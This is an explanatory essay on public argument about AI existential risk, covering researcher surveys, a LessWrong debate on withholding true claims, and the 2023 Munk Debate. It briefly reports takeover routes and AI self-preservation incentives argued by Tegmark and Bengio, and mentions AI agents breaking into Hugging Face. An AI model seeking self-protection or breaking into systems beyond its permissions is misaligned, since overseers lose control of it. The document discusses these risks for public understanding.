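# Evidence and public belief in arguments about AI risk

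## Two kinds of argument about AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most concerns about this risk involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. People argue publicly about two questions, which they often confuse. The first is whether the danger is real, and the second is how talking about it in a certain way will affect what the public believes or does.

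### Who warns and who objects

Some of the warnings come from the field's best-known scientists. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has put the danger at 10% within a decade. Both appear in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, as does the less famous Jacob Coxon, who set off the argument of September 2026. Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. He resigned and posted on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

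Others in the field soon backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, put the chance of extinction within the decade above 10%, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Among company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing AI development, and The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google's parent company among those who supported him. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI take the same warnings to voters and legislators.

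The objectors have less in common. The Pentagon rejected the extinction warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Some people in the industry think the scenarios are fiction. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News, in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, that the arguments "just don’t really hold water". Others suspect that the companies' warnings are marketing. More cautious doubters assess each scenario separately. The Gulf News article cites researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who concluded in 2025 that AI could not currently cause nuclear weapons to be used, because of the safeguards on command systems. They added that this could change if militaries build AI into the decision-making chain.

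A third group of critics wants attention on harms that people already suffer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) takes this position and supports it with a survey of researchers who had written AI papers. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and 4,260 responses were kept for analysis. The team hand-sorted 3,718 written answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, while 9% named misinformation, 7% jobs and about 3% existential risk.

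That 3% measures what researchers worry about most, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fake news. The team also counted "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately, though many who warn of existential risk would include both. Adding all three gives at most about 8%. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey (5,318 of 99,516), two years before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The figures are good evidence that extinction was not the main worry of most AI researchers in 2024, but poor evidence about how likely it is.

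### The 10% example

An evidence-focused argument uses data, theory or reasoning to address whether a claim about AI is true. A belief-focused argument is about what people will believe or do if they hear the claim, whether or not it is true. AI researchers also have belief-focused worries. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5.4% worried most about non-experts misunderstanding AI and 5.1% about hype, and both were more common answers than existential risk.

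An invented case shows the difference. A speaker tells a full hall that there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone.

The evidence-focused question is what the 10% is based on. When an insurer says that 10% of a certain type of boiler fails within twenty years, the number comes from counting boilers. Nobody can count past cases of superintelligence to see how many led to extinction, so the speaker's number must come from somewhere else. Suppose the speaker multiplies three estimates: a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within the period, a 40% chance that its goals then conflict with human survival, and a 50% chance that people then fail to stop it. The result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. A critic who puts the middle step at 4% gets 1% overall, and the two can argue about what training does to an AI system's goals. If the speaker has no chain of estimates, no model and no data,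 the critic can point that out, and the number then deserves about as much weight as the speaker's general judgement.

The belief-focused question is instead whether the people in the hall will mistake a personal guess for a measured frequency and interpret the 10% the same way as the figure for boilers.

Any combination of answers to the two questions is possible. A speaker with an excellent model may leave the audience thinking that somebody ran an experiment. Another speaker may be guessing wildly and say so to an audience that understands this.

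Hinton's own 10% figure is a real example. He told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and according to International Business Times he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it." Together, the two remarks gave viewers enough context to interpret the number correctly, which readers who saw only the number in a headline lacked.

Surveys that collect such numbers from many experts raise the same difficulty. In 2023 a team led by Katja Grace asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". O'Donovan and colleagues object that the question assumes respondents have privileged access to the future, and that the resulting figures hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. The first objection is evidence-focused, since the average is still based on guesses, while the second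 concerns how readers will interpret that average.

### Three uses of a belief-focused argument

The first use is to show that a claim is false, which cannot work. If the chance of extinction is 10%, it is still 10% when everyone in the audience wrongly believes that someone measured it. Rejecting a claim because of the effects of believing it is called an appeal to consequences. The term also covers citing those effects as a reason to keep quiet. President Donald Trump came close to this second version in September 2026, when he argued that casting doubt on AI development could benefit China, according to The New Indian Express. Perhaps it could, but China's gain or loss is not evidence about whether Coxon was right about the danger.

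The second use is to justify withholding or rewording a claim. The argument can succeed here, but it needs more premises than people usually supply. Listeners must be likely to misread the claim, the misreading must do real harm, and the alternative must do less harm, counting the harm of leaving people without something true. Rewording often meets these conditions easily. "My own guess is about 10%, and nobody has a reliable way to work it out" takes a few seconds longer to say and leaves nothing out. Withholding is much harder to justify, since an audience that wanted a scientist's honest judgement doesn't get it. The condescension objection, that a belief-focused argument treats the public as unable to weigh evidence that the speaker can weigh, also applies mainly to withholding. Coxon accused company executives of something between rewording and withholding, writing that they "couch their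 phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

How much a speaker may adjust depends partly on what the speaker is trying to do. *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a review by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, separates informing people from persuading them. If someone understands the science but acts against it, a communicator who meant to persuade has failed, but one who meant to inform has not. The committee notes that scientists disagree about where to draw the line between the two. In the case of the 10%, a speaker who wants to inform has a reason to add the hedge however it affects the audience's alarm, while a speaker who wants support for a law has a reason to find out first whether the hedge would lose votes.

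People often justify softening a claim by citing the Overton window, the range of views that people can state in public at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. Joseph Overton, of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s to describe only the range of policies that politicians can support without undue risk to their election. In his account, slow changes in a society's values usually move the window, and politicians seldom do. Rebecca Brown, on an Oxford ethics blog, adds that Overton thought a think tank should work on shifting the window, since almost no politician will take up a policy that the public finds unacceptable. Writers have since applied the term to opinions of every kind, as the Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* records. People who argue about AI can use the idea to justify opposite choices, depending on how they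 predict an audience will react. One speaker avoids mentioning extinction so as not to sound like a crank, while another mentions it so that the next person who does will sound less like one.

The third use is prediction, the one that evidence can settle. "Listeners will take the 10% for a measured frequency" is a claim about people, which a researcher can test with a survey experiment that randomly assigns people to read different texts and compares their answers. Half the participants read the bare number, half read it with the hedge, and everyone then answers a question about where the figure came from. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second say that scientists measured it, the fear was justified and the rewording works. If 10% of each group say so, the fear was unfounded.

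The test is worth running because a speaker's sense of what listeners understand may be wrong. The National Academies committee cites research showing that communicators tend to overestimate both what most people know about a subject and their own effectiveness. But a single poll does not settle much. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys of attitudes to AI, mainly from the United States and Britain, and warn that results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask. They also point out that what people think about something differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. So even if a poll found that listeners misread the 10%, it would not establish that they panic or vote differently.

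### The deficit model

Many predictions about audiences rest on the deficit model, the view that public mistrust of science comes from ignorance and that more information cures it. *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (Bauer, Allum and Miller, 2007) traces the model's history in research on the public understanding of science (PUS). From the 1960s researchers measured scientific literacy with quiz questions, such as whether the sun goes round the earth, and diagnosed a lack of knowledge. After 1985 the concern moved to attitudes, under an assumption that Bauer, Allum and Miller sum up as "the more you know, the more you love it". From the 1990s critics argued that the deficit lay in scientific institutions, which they said held prejudices about an ignorant public.

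The sociologist Brian Wynne named the deficit model in a draft paper for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. He was criticising it, and it is less clear who had ever held it. In *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, Nerlich (2017) examined the report usually thought to be its source, written for the Royal Society in 1985 by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer, and found no real endorsement there. The Bodmer report argued that better understanding would improve public decisions, but said this was not because people would then make the "right" ones. A colleague later pointed her to a passage in the report that is closer to the model. It says that people who know more science give more support to basic research, and concludes that scientists need to explain its value.

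Wynne's complaint was partly about how experts behave. In his account, scientists who assume an ignorant public do not trust it, and the public returns the mistrust. Surveys then pick up negative attitudes, which the scientists read as proof of ignorance. The National Academies committee gave four further reasons why the model often fails:

- The science on a question is seldom completely settled, and experts can often interpret the facts in more than one way.
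- Most people hear about science through the media or through organisations with aims of their own, and their trust in the source affects what they make of it.
- People decide by their values as well as by facts, so more knowledge need not change the decision.
- A message that works for one audience may fail with another.

The committee's summary calls the model "wrong", but the body of the report says only that it frequently does not hold, which fits the data better. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys and found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and viewing science favourably. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined the same relationship among about 149,000 people in 144 countries. People who knew more were more favourable in every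 country except Morocco, but the link was weak. With other factors held constant, a difference of one standard deviation in science literacy went with a difference of 0.16 in attitude. The literacy scale also had only three questions, one of which was whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine.

On contested subjects the pattern can disappear or reverse. Sturgis and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about the science of biofuels saw greater risks in them. Knowledge seems to make opinions firmer more reliably than it makes them favorable. Bauer and colleagues note that attitudes based on knowledge, whether for or against, are harder to change. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) observe in *The lure of rationality* that knowledge often matters less than trust. Trust matters for the 10% figure because most listeners cannot check it and must accept or reject it according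 to what they think of the speaker.

Both sides of the AI dispute can fall into deficit thinking. People who warn of extinction may assume that anyone who understood the argument would share their alarm, while their opponents may assume that people would be less alarmed if they knew how the systems work. One respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues worried most that people don't recognise current AI as statistical methods with a fancy name. Surveys give little support to either assumption. Dreksler and colleagues report that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can also be more concerned about particular risks.

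Information can still be useful, and Nerlich complains that the campaign against the deficit model pushed aside the simple job of giving people facts. If a listener thinks that somebody measured the 10%, the speaker can correct that in a sentence. But the research gives no reason to expect that the listener will then agree with the speaker about AI.

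## The objection that arguing from public error is condescending

In the summer of 2019, members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued over whether people should hold back a true statement because of how others will take it. The argument began with Jessica Taylor's *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (2019), a fictional conversation that never mentions AI. Taylor wrote that she was exasperated to find the question still open. She said she had no single real case in mind, but she was thinking partly of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which charities and causes do the most good. She had seen people in the movement object to criticism because of its effects. AI came up in the comments, when one reader described a point about it that they believed but would never make in public.

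### The drowning puppies

Taylor's characters, Carter and Quinn, are talking in a town square with a few onlookers. A charity called People Against Drowning Puppies says that it saved 2,170 puppies last year on a budget of $1.2 million, or $553 per puppy. Carter has spoken to former employees and calculates that the real number was 138, or about $8,700 per puppy. Quinn replies that saying so is bad, whether or not it is true.

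Carter calls this a fallacy, and Quinn reasonably replies that if saying something does harm, that is a reason not to say it. Carter accepts this for personal decisions. But harm would not make the lower number wrong, and Quinn has not yet shown that publishing it would do any. Quinn then argues that the charity is good and should get more donations, that publishing the number will reduce donations, and that more puppies will drown as a result.

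Carter objects that this ignores the fact that people would also learn how well charities really perform. The conversation has also moved from the fairly easy question of how many puppies the charity saved to the very hard question of how public criticism affects society. When Carter asks why Quinn thinks the charity is good, Quinn says the staff are nice and hardworking. Carter points out that the number 138 is evidence against this. Quinn, who has already argued that mentioning the number does harm, answers that Carter shouldn't mention it.

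That last step is circular, and Taylor's case rests mainly on it. Quinn wants to keep the number quiet because the charity is good, but the number is some of the best evidence about whether the charity is good. Whether a statement does harm is a factual question, so Carter and Quinn can answer it only if neither rules out facts because of their effects. Carter adds that if everyone were as willing as Quinn to lie for a good cause, Quinn would have been hearing well-meant lies for years and would have little reason to trust any belief about the charity.

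They finally agree on a rule. A group may weigh the consequences and decide in advance that certain subjects, such as other people's sex lives, are off limits. Individuals may also keep quiet about something true. But once a discussion is under way, nobody may answer a relevant claim by saying that it is harmful to make.

One reader summarized the argument as saying that if people suppress the evidence against a belief, the belief is unreliable and so cannot justify the suppression. A commenter called Said tested this against the laws in some European countries that forbid Holocaust denial. Said opposes those laws but pointed out that researchers had established the facts freely, before the laws existed, so the laws do not make belief in the Holocaust unreliable. The first reader accepted that strong evidence from free inquiry could justify suppression, but added that fewer people would have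 seen such evidence over time. Nobody has evidence of that quality about superintelligence, so someone who hides a point to protect the public's beliefs about AI is in much the same position as Quinn.

### A harder example

Jeff Kaufman, who blogs about effective altruism, thought that Taylor had chosen too easy a case. In *Appeals to Consequences*, posted on 19 July 2019, he argued that publishing the number 138 clearly does more good than harm, because donors need to know which charities work. Readers therefore side with Carter without facing a real conflict.

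In Kaufman's replacement scenario, Carter is a researcher whose small study of a new infant vaccine finds raised rates of autism. If the study is right, other researchers will confirm it and the vaccine will be abandoned. More probably, they will find a flaw. But newspapers might also report that scientists finally admit that vaccines cause autism. Parents might then refuse other vaccines, and people would die of measles. Kaufman concludes that Carter should tell colleagues and the regulator, seek funding for a larger study, and avoid the mainstream press. He thinks people should generally speak freely among friends and colleagues, and take more care with large audiences that share less of their background.

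Taylor replied in the comments that she had never claimed a duty to tell everyone everything. She argued that Carter should first weigh the study as evidence about vaccines, and only then ask what harm publicity would do. Carter might still decide that the result was probably a fluke and show it only to other academics. Taylor and Kaufman therefore nearly agreed on what Carter should do.

Another reader of *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* wanted Quinn to ask how sure Carter was. Someone who is 90% confident that a charity is dishonest should say so. At 55% the decision is harder, because a mistaken accusation may do lasting damage to the charity's reputation. The reader suggested asking the charity first, or asking in public whether anyone can explain its figures. Either would let Carter raise the evidence without claiming more than it supports.

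### The exchange about advanced AI

Two other commenters disagreed with each other about public discussion in general. Eli wrote that "nuance doesn’t travel well in the public sphere", because someone overhears one sentence and repeats it to friends as your view. Eli concluded that people need private places to think without worrying about the effects. A commenter whom others in the thread call Zack answered that private thinking depends on public information. When friends meet to decide which policy to support, they mostly use arguments and evidence they picked up in public, so if everyone else has simplified those for safety, the friends have only the simplified versions to work from.

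Another commenter said they held back out of guilt about harming the discussion rather than fear of what might happen to them. Zack asked how explaining a correct thought could do harm. The commenter gave the example of their belief that the prospect of advanced AI makes stopping global warming much less valuable than people would otherwise think, presumably because AI would transform or end the world first. They considered this "a perfectly correct point" but were willing never to make it, because many people would respond by "updating against the prospect of advanced AI", or becoming less convinced that it is coming. The commenter cared much more whether people were right about AI than whether they were right about the value of climate work.

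Zack replied that this would harm only the commenter's "faction in a marketing war", not the discussion. When people honestly explain their beliefs in public, strangers can learn from the arguments that actually persuaded them and combine those arguments with things the speakers don't know. Zack then asked anyone who thinks they can process arguments but other people can't, "how do you account for your own existence?" Zack claimed an IQ of about 130, which is high but not rare, and an interest in argument that began before LessWrong. If arguments could persuade Zack, they could also persuade many people the forum had never heard of.

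The question is a good one, but it exaggerates the commenter's claim. They had said that many people would make a mistake about this one argument, not that the public can't follow arguments in general. They feared an argument that "would make people stupid in a particular way". They said that leaving out such an argument is very different from hiding one that would give people a good reason to change their minds.

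The distinction is reasonable, but it requires the speaker to know which changes of mind are mistakes, and the climate example does not show that the speaker knows this. Suppose a listener is 50% sure that advanced AI is coming soon and 80% sure that climate work is extremely valuable, and the speaker convinces the listener that both cannot be true. At least one figure has to fall, because the probabilities of two claims that cannot both be true cannot add up to more than 100%. The listener could cut the climate figure to 50%, as the speaker hopes, or cut the AI figure to 20%. Both responses are consistent, and which is better depends on the evidence for each belief. A listener who becomes more doubtful about AI may have understood the argument correctly. The speaker may have failed to persuade that listener, and withholding the point would hide that failure.

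Zack offered a way to tell when a speaker has stopped informing people and started marketing to them. The commenter's method was to avoid mentioning an unwelcome implication of a belief, so that people wouldn't reject the belief to escape it. That method would work equally well for selling Coke to people loyal to Pepsi. Since it wins converts whether or not the belief is true, the number of converts isn't evidence for the belief.

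Zack was less generous about the people who would respond badly, calling them "the people who don't matter", and asked whether anyone planned to make AI safe by lobbying Congress. This is at least as dismissive of the public as the view Zack was attacking. A later reply in the thread says that, as of 2024, lobbying Congress for a ban on scaling up AI had become part of the plan. People who want a law need the support of voters who will never read a forum, so they have to consider how those voters will understand them.

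### The objection in numbered steps

Zack's question contains most of the condescension objection, which has four steps when set out in full:

1. A speaker withholds a claim, or attacks someone else for making it, because listeners would misread it.
2. This assumes that the listeners cannot weigh what the speaker has weighed.
3. Speakers seldom have evidence for that assumption.
4. So the speaker is making a decision that belongs to the listeners.

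Defenders of belief-focused arguments can deny the second step by saying that listeners differ from the speaker in time and background, not in ability. Eli made a version of this reply, arguing that onlookers often lack the attention and motivation to follow someone's full reasoning, so they reduce it to something simpler. This is plainly true of a person who hears one sentence on the radio. Another commenter used an example to show when the reply works. Someone who has five minutes with a man called Bob and spends them on AI has only chosen a topic, but someone who avoids climate change because they think Bob "can't handle the truth" about it has made a judgement about him.

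When lack of time is the obstacle, the remedy is more explanation, and a book or an hour-long interview has room for it. If the speaker would still leave the point out there, time was not the reason. The defenders in the thread also did not always limit their explanations to time and background. Eli listed ability first among the things onlookers may lack, and thought that a broader audience reasons less well on average. That may be correct, but it is the assumption that the objection describes.

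Kaufman's vaccine study supports a different reply, that speakers are responsible for misreadings they can foresee. A commenter called Vaniver argued more generally that a sentence should be true as the speaker understands it and also convey roughly the right thing to the people who hear it. Zack agreed that authors should write in language their audience will understand. Taylor's own dialogue gives a small example. Several readers took the puppy charity for a veiled attack on real organisations, and one of them complained at length about accusations of dishonesty against effective altruists. Taylor told him that he was off-topic, but she conceded that a less political example would have caused less confusion, which she could do without thinking any less of her readers.

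This reply also challenges the last step of the objection. If a misreading harmed only the person who misread, that person could fairly claim the right to take the risk. In Kaufman's case the victims are children who catch measles because their parents believed a headline. The decision does not belong to the parents alone, so the speaker has a duty to people who will never hear the claim. But if the vaccine is dangerous, Carter's silence will harm infants too, which is why Kaufman has Carter inform the regulator immediately.

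Speakers' responsibility for misreadings needs a limit, or anyone could silence them by misunderstanding on purpose. A sensible limit is to hold them responsible only for what an attentive listener with no stake in the matter would take their words to mean. The danger in Kaufman's example is easy to foresee because the false belief that vaccines cause autism was already widespread. Someone who merely feels that the public will panic about AI has much less evidence.

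The third step of the objection is open to a factual reply, because researchers have measured some misunderstandings. If an experiment shows that people misread a particular wording, a speaker who changes it is acting on evidence. But each measurement covers one text and one kind of audience. Evidence that people misread a percentage would justify explaining the percentage, but not a general belief that the public can't be trusted with the subject.

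After these replies, the objection still defeats some belief-focused arguments for withholding or rewording a claim. It succeeds against a speaker who withholds something relevant, has no evidence that people would misread it, and had room to explain it. It does not count against rewording that leaves nothing out. A belief-focused argument cannot show that a claim is false, whether or not the argument is condescending. The objection also does not refute predictions about audiences. "Most people will misunderstand this" may be insulting and still be correct, and a critic who rejects it only because it is insulting has made Quinn's mistake.

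Eli defended holding back in public but set a limit that Zack could accept. In Eli's view, speakers may reasonably worry that people will misunderstand them, but they should not hide a real drawback of their own policy from people who would understand it correctly. Eli called hiding it "commons destroying".

### How researchers' views compare with the public's

The third step of the objection is that speakers seldom have evidence that the public weighs things worse than they do. One way to look for such evidence is to ask experts and the public the same questions. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London did this in the 2024 survey in which few AI researchers named extinction as their main worry. The team expected the two groups to hold markedly different opinions.

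The team found its researchers among people whose papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing appeared on a preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. About 77% of those who answered worked at universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States. The survey was available only in English. The team took several questions from earlier surveys of the British public, including one that the Office for National Statistics ran in 2023. Besides risks and benefits, the questions covered training data, how AI decisions are explained, and who should be responsible for the effects of AI systems.

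| Answer | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI will not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37% |
| "Don't know", on the same training question | 5% | 25% |

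The public and the researchers differed widely over benefits but much less over harms. When they picked possible harms from a list, both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Next came worse customer service for the public and reduced contact between people for the researchers. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world and answered a year later, though the team that surveyed them found no substantial difference between the British researchers and the rest on any major issue.

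Agreement about the main harms is evidence against the claim that the public's fears about AI bear no relation to the experts'. It does not prove that both groups reasoned equally well, because people can give the same answer for different reasons, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers probably understood the questions in a more technical way. A quarter of the public answered "don't know" to a question about training data, which fits the idea that the public differs from researchers in background. The differences over benefits do not show that the public is mistaken either, because researchers have chosen to spend their careers on AI, and that could explain some of their optimism.

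Many experts do seem to hold the attitude criticised in the condescension objection. Researchers in universities, companies and the public sector agreed in similar numbers that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Those in companies were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much. O'Donovan and colleagues rely on earlier research to reject the deficit model's explanation of mistrust. Their own survey questioned only researchers, so it could not test why the public mistrusts AI.

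Computer scientists also disagree among themselves about the largest risks. In the survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental tasks, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. The survey didn't define AGI, so some of the split may come from different ideas of what it is. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. So an expert who withholds an argument about extinction because the public would misjudge it would first have to explain why other experts judge it so differently.

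O'Donovan and colleagues end with a belief-focused argument of their own. They suggest that public debate about AI, which a few powerful voices dominate, may be alienating people and discouraging them from taking part in decisions. Testing this would require a survey of the public, for instance one that gives some people articles about extinction and others articles about fraud or jobs, then asks both groups whether they would attend a meeting on AI policy.

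## Live audiences: the Munk Debate of 2023 and a Harvard book talk of 2026

At two public events, people answered the same question about the danger of AI before and after hearing the arguments. One was a debate in the Canadian Munk Debates series, held at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall on 22 June 2023. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio as speakers for the motion, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as speakers against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton but were on opposite sides, so the audience could not settle the matter by siding with the experts.

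### What the four speakers argued

Before the debate, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded interviews with all four debaters, which the Canadian outlet The Hub published. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the debate recording, outlines what they said on stage.

Tegmark argued mainly that as technology becomes more powerful, so does the damage that one mistake or one attacker can do. He described three ways in which AI that outperforms people at everything could end human control. Its goals might conflict with ours, as ours conflicted with the survival of species we drove extinct. Someone might order an obedient system to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until people no longer control anything important.

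Bengio relied more on misuse and uncertainty. He argued that the brain is a biological machine, so there is no scientific reason why people could not build machines that are just as intelligent. He told The Hub that once such machines are easy to obtain, somebody will almost certainly give them malicious or misguided instructions. He added that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, because it has to survive to achieve it. He didn't claim to know when this would happen, but thought that work on the problem should start whether it takes three years or thirty.

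LeCun agreed that machines would eventually surpass people but thought that making them safe was an engineering problem, as it was for jet engines. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people and improve them gradually. He argued that the desire to dominate comes from evolving as a social species, not from intelligence, so a machine need not have it. If AI can't be made safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". He had in mind a design in which built-in objectives and safety constraints control the system's behaviour, but he told The Hub that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works". One commenter on the debate thought he might have misled the audience by not making this clear on stage.

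Mitchell denied that AI of this kind was coming in the foreseeable future. She said that current systems have no desires and learn from text, which leaves out much of what people know from living in the world. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines. She also thought it made no sense to imagine a machine that was smarter than people in every way but misunderstood what they asked for. The usual reply is that the machine might understand what people meant but not be motivated to do it.

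These arguments all focus on evidence, although some are much stronger than others. Each speaker also used arguments of another kind. Mitchell told The Hub that talk of extinction could harm the way people think about AI and deprive them of some of its benefits, and on stage she compared it to stopping vaccines because of unfounded fears. She also called it "great marketing" for a company to say its AI could destroy humanity. LeCun pointed to past panics about new technology. Tegmark complained of "denialism" about the risk, and both he and Bengio compared AI companies to industries that had hidden or denied the harm they did.

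Mitchell's vaccine comparison works only if the fears about AI are unfounded, which was the question being debated. The arguments about motives are not all equally relevant. If companies put profit before safety, that counts against LeCun's claim that nobody will build dangerous machines. A company's motive for issuing warnings is a reason to discount those warnings, but it doesn't bear on whether Bengio, a university professor, is right.

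### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening. A result of 61% to 39% appeared on the screen, the moderator asked for a show of hands, and the organisers later collected votes by email. The official result in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) is a swing of 3 percentage points to LeCun and Mitchell, which implies a final vote of about 64% to 36%. The blog Global Nerdy put the swing at 4 points.

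LeCun and Mitchell won because Munk Debates gives victory to the side that gains votes, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. As one commenter pointed out, this rule favours the side that starts with fewer supporters. If a fraction *x* of each side switches for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments, the majority falls from 67% to 67 − 67*x* + 33*x*, or 67 − 34*x*. It falls by 3 points if *x* is only about 0.09, or one person in eleven on each side.

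It is also unclear how many people answered the email vote. If 500 people chosen at random had replied, chance alone could easily have moved the result by 3 or 4 points. The people who did reply were probably not a random sample.

The organisers published only totals, so nobody can tell whether a few people changed their minds or many did so in opposite directions. The vote also did not measure how likely people thought the danger was, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who put it at 60% could both have voted for the motion. According to Video Highlight, the moderator defined existential risk only after the rebuttals, so some people may have cast their first vote with a vaguer danger in mind. Even a large, carefully measured swing would have shown which side was more persuasive rather than which was right.

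### Whether the sceptics relied on rules of thumb

Two supporters of the motion wrote long analyses on LessWrong. One reviewed the debate as a contest and asked why Bengio and Tegmark had not done better. The reviewer answered that they had offered reasoning while LeCun and Mitchell had offered heuristics, or rules of thumb based on past experience. The main example was that people have always feared new technology and things have turned out well, so there is no need to fear AI. The reviewer thought such rules persuade audiences because everybody already knows them, but are unreliable in unusual times.

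Commenters replied that Tegmark had used one too when he traced the growing power of weapons from rocks to nuclear bombs. The reviewer answered that this illustrated his case but wasn't its basis. A commenter who doubts that AI will cause extinction thought the distinction was useless. This commenter considered the growing power of weapons weak evidence that AI is dangerous and past hype about AI weak evidence that it isn't, and thought people should argue about how strong each is.

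This is the better approach, and it helps show what is wrong with the argument from past panics. If a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to look back on it, so anyone counting past warnings will see only false alarms. The record still shows how easily people raise false alarms, which is a good reason to ask for the reasons behind a warning. But LeCun and Mitchell also made arguments about how AI works, LeCun about the desire to dominate and Mitchell about learning from text, and the reviewer undersold them.

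The reviewer also objected to Mitchell's description of her opponents' view as ungrounded speculation, calling it a way to dismiss people without giving an argument. The sceptical commenter thought a speaker may politely call a view nonsense if they then give reasons. The reviewer agreed, and the two disagreed only about whether Mitchell had given reasons.

The reviewer advised future debaters to be polite, explain why familiar rules of thumb do not apply to AI, and set out a framework at the start so that listeners can follow the later exchanges. This would help an audience judge the arguments. The reviewer also suggested that each side include somebody with more extreme views. Mitchell's flat dismissal might have made LeCun look moderate, so Bengio might have done better beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Several commenters expected that to backfire. The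 tactic also fails the test that Zack proposed in the argument over appeals to consequences, because an extremist makes a moderate ally more persuasive whether or not the moderate is right.

The reviewer considered even a small loss of support a failure, like telling people that their building is on fire and then seeing a few of them decide to stay. But that speaker already knows there is a fire, which was the very question the Munk audience had come to hear debated. The reviewer also admitted to being among the 8% who would not change their minds, which another LessWrong member called corrosive to finding the truth. The reviewer then explained that this was a prediction about the debate's effect, and that a surprising new fact from LeCun or Mitchell could have changed it.

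The review gave Bengio's estimate of the existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio explained in the comments that the figure was an estimate for superhuman AI, not for existential risk, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. The reviewer had misunderstood what the figure referred to despite listening attentively, knowing the subject and agreeing with Bengio.

### Five ways of talking past each other

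The author of the other analysis was less interested in who had won. This writer listed five ways in which the two sides had failed to address each other:

1. LeCun said that there was no threat because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that somebody would solve it. A visitor may think that fire is no great danger to a city, but the fire chief has to worry about it constantly.
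2. The speakers kept changing the subject to how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether systems like ChatGPT would lead to it. If astronomers expected a giant meteor to hit the earth in 2123, people would already call it an existential threat.
3. Both sides chose some of their points for the impression they gave of the other side. This may win debates, but it doesn't help anyone find the truth.
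4. All four speakers and the moderator drifted into what governments should do. A person can think that alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting to bring back Prohibition.
5. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which takes for granted that the motion is false.

The fourth point is the most useful for public argument, because many people hear "this is dangerous" as "the government should ban it". A person can believe the first without the second. The writer, for example, put the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years above 50%, but was weakly against a proposed ban on training very large AI systems. Timing also belongs with policy, because it matters little to whether AI is a threat at all but a great deal to whether governments should act this year.

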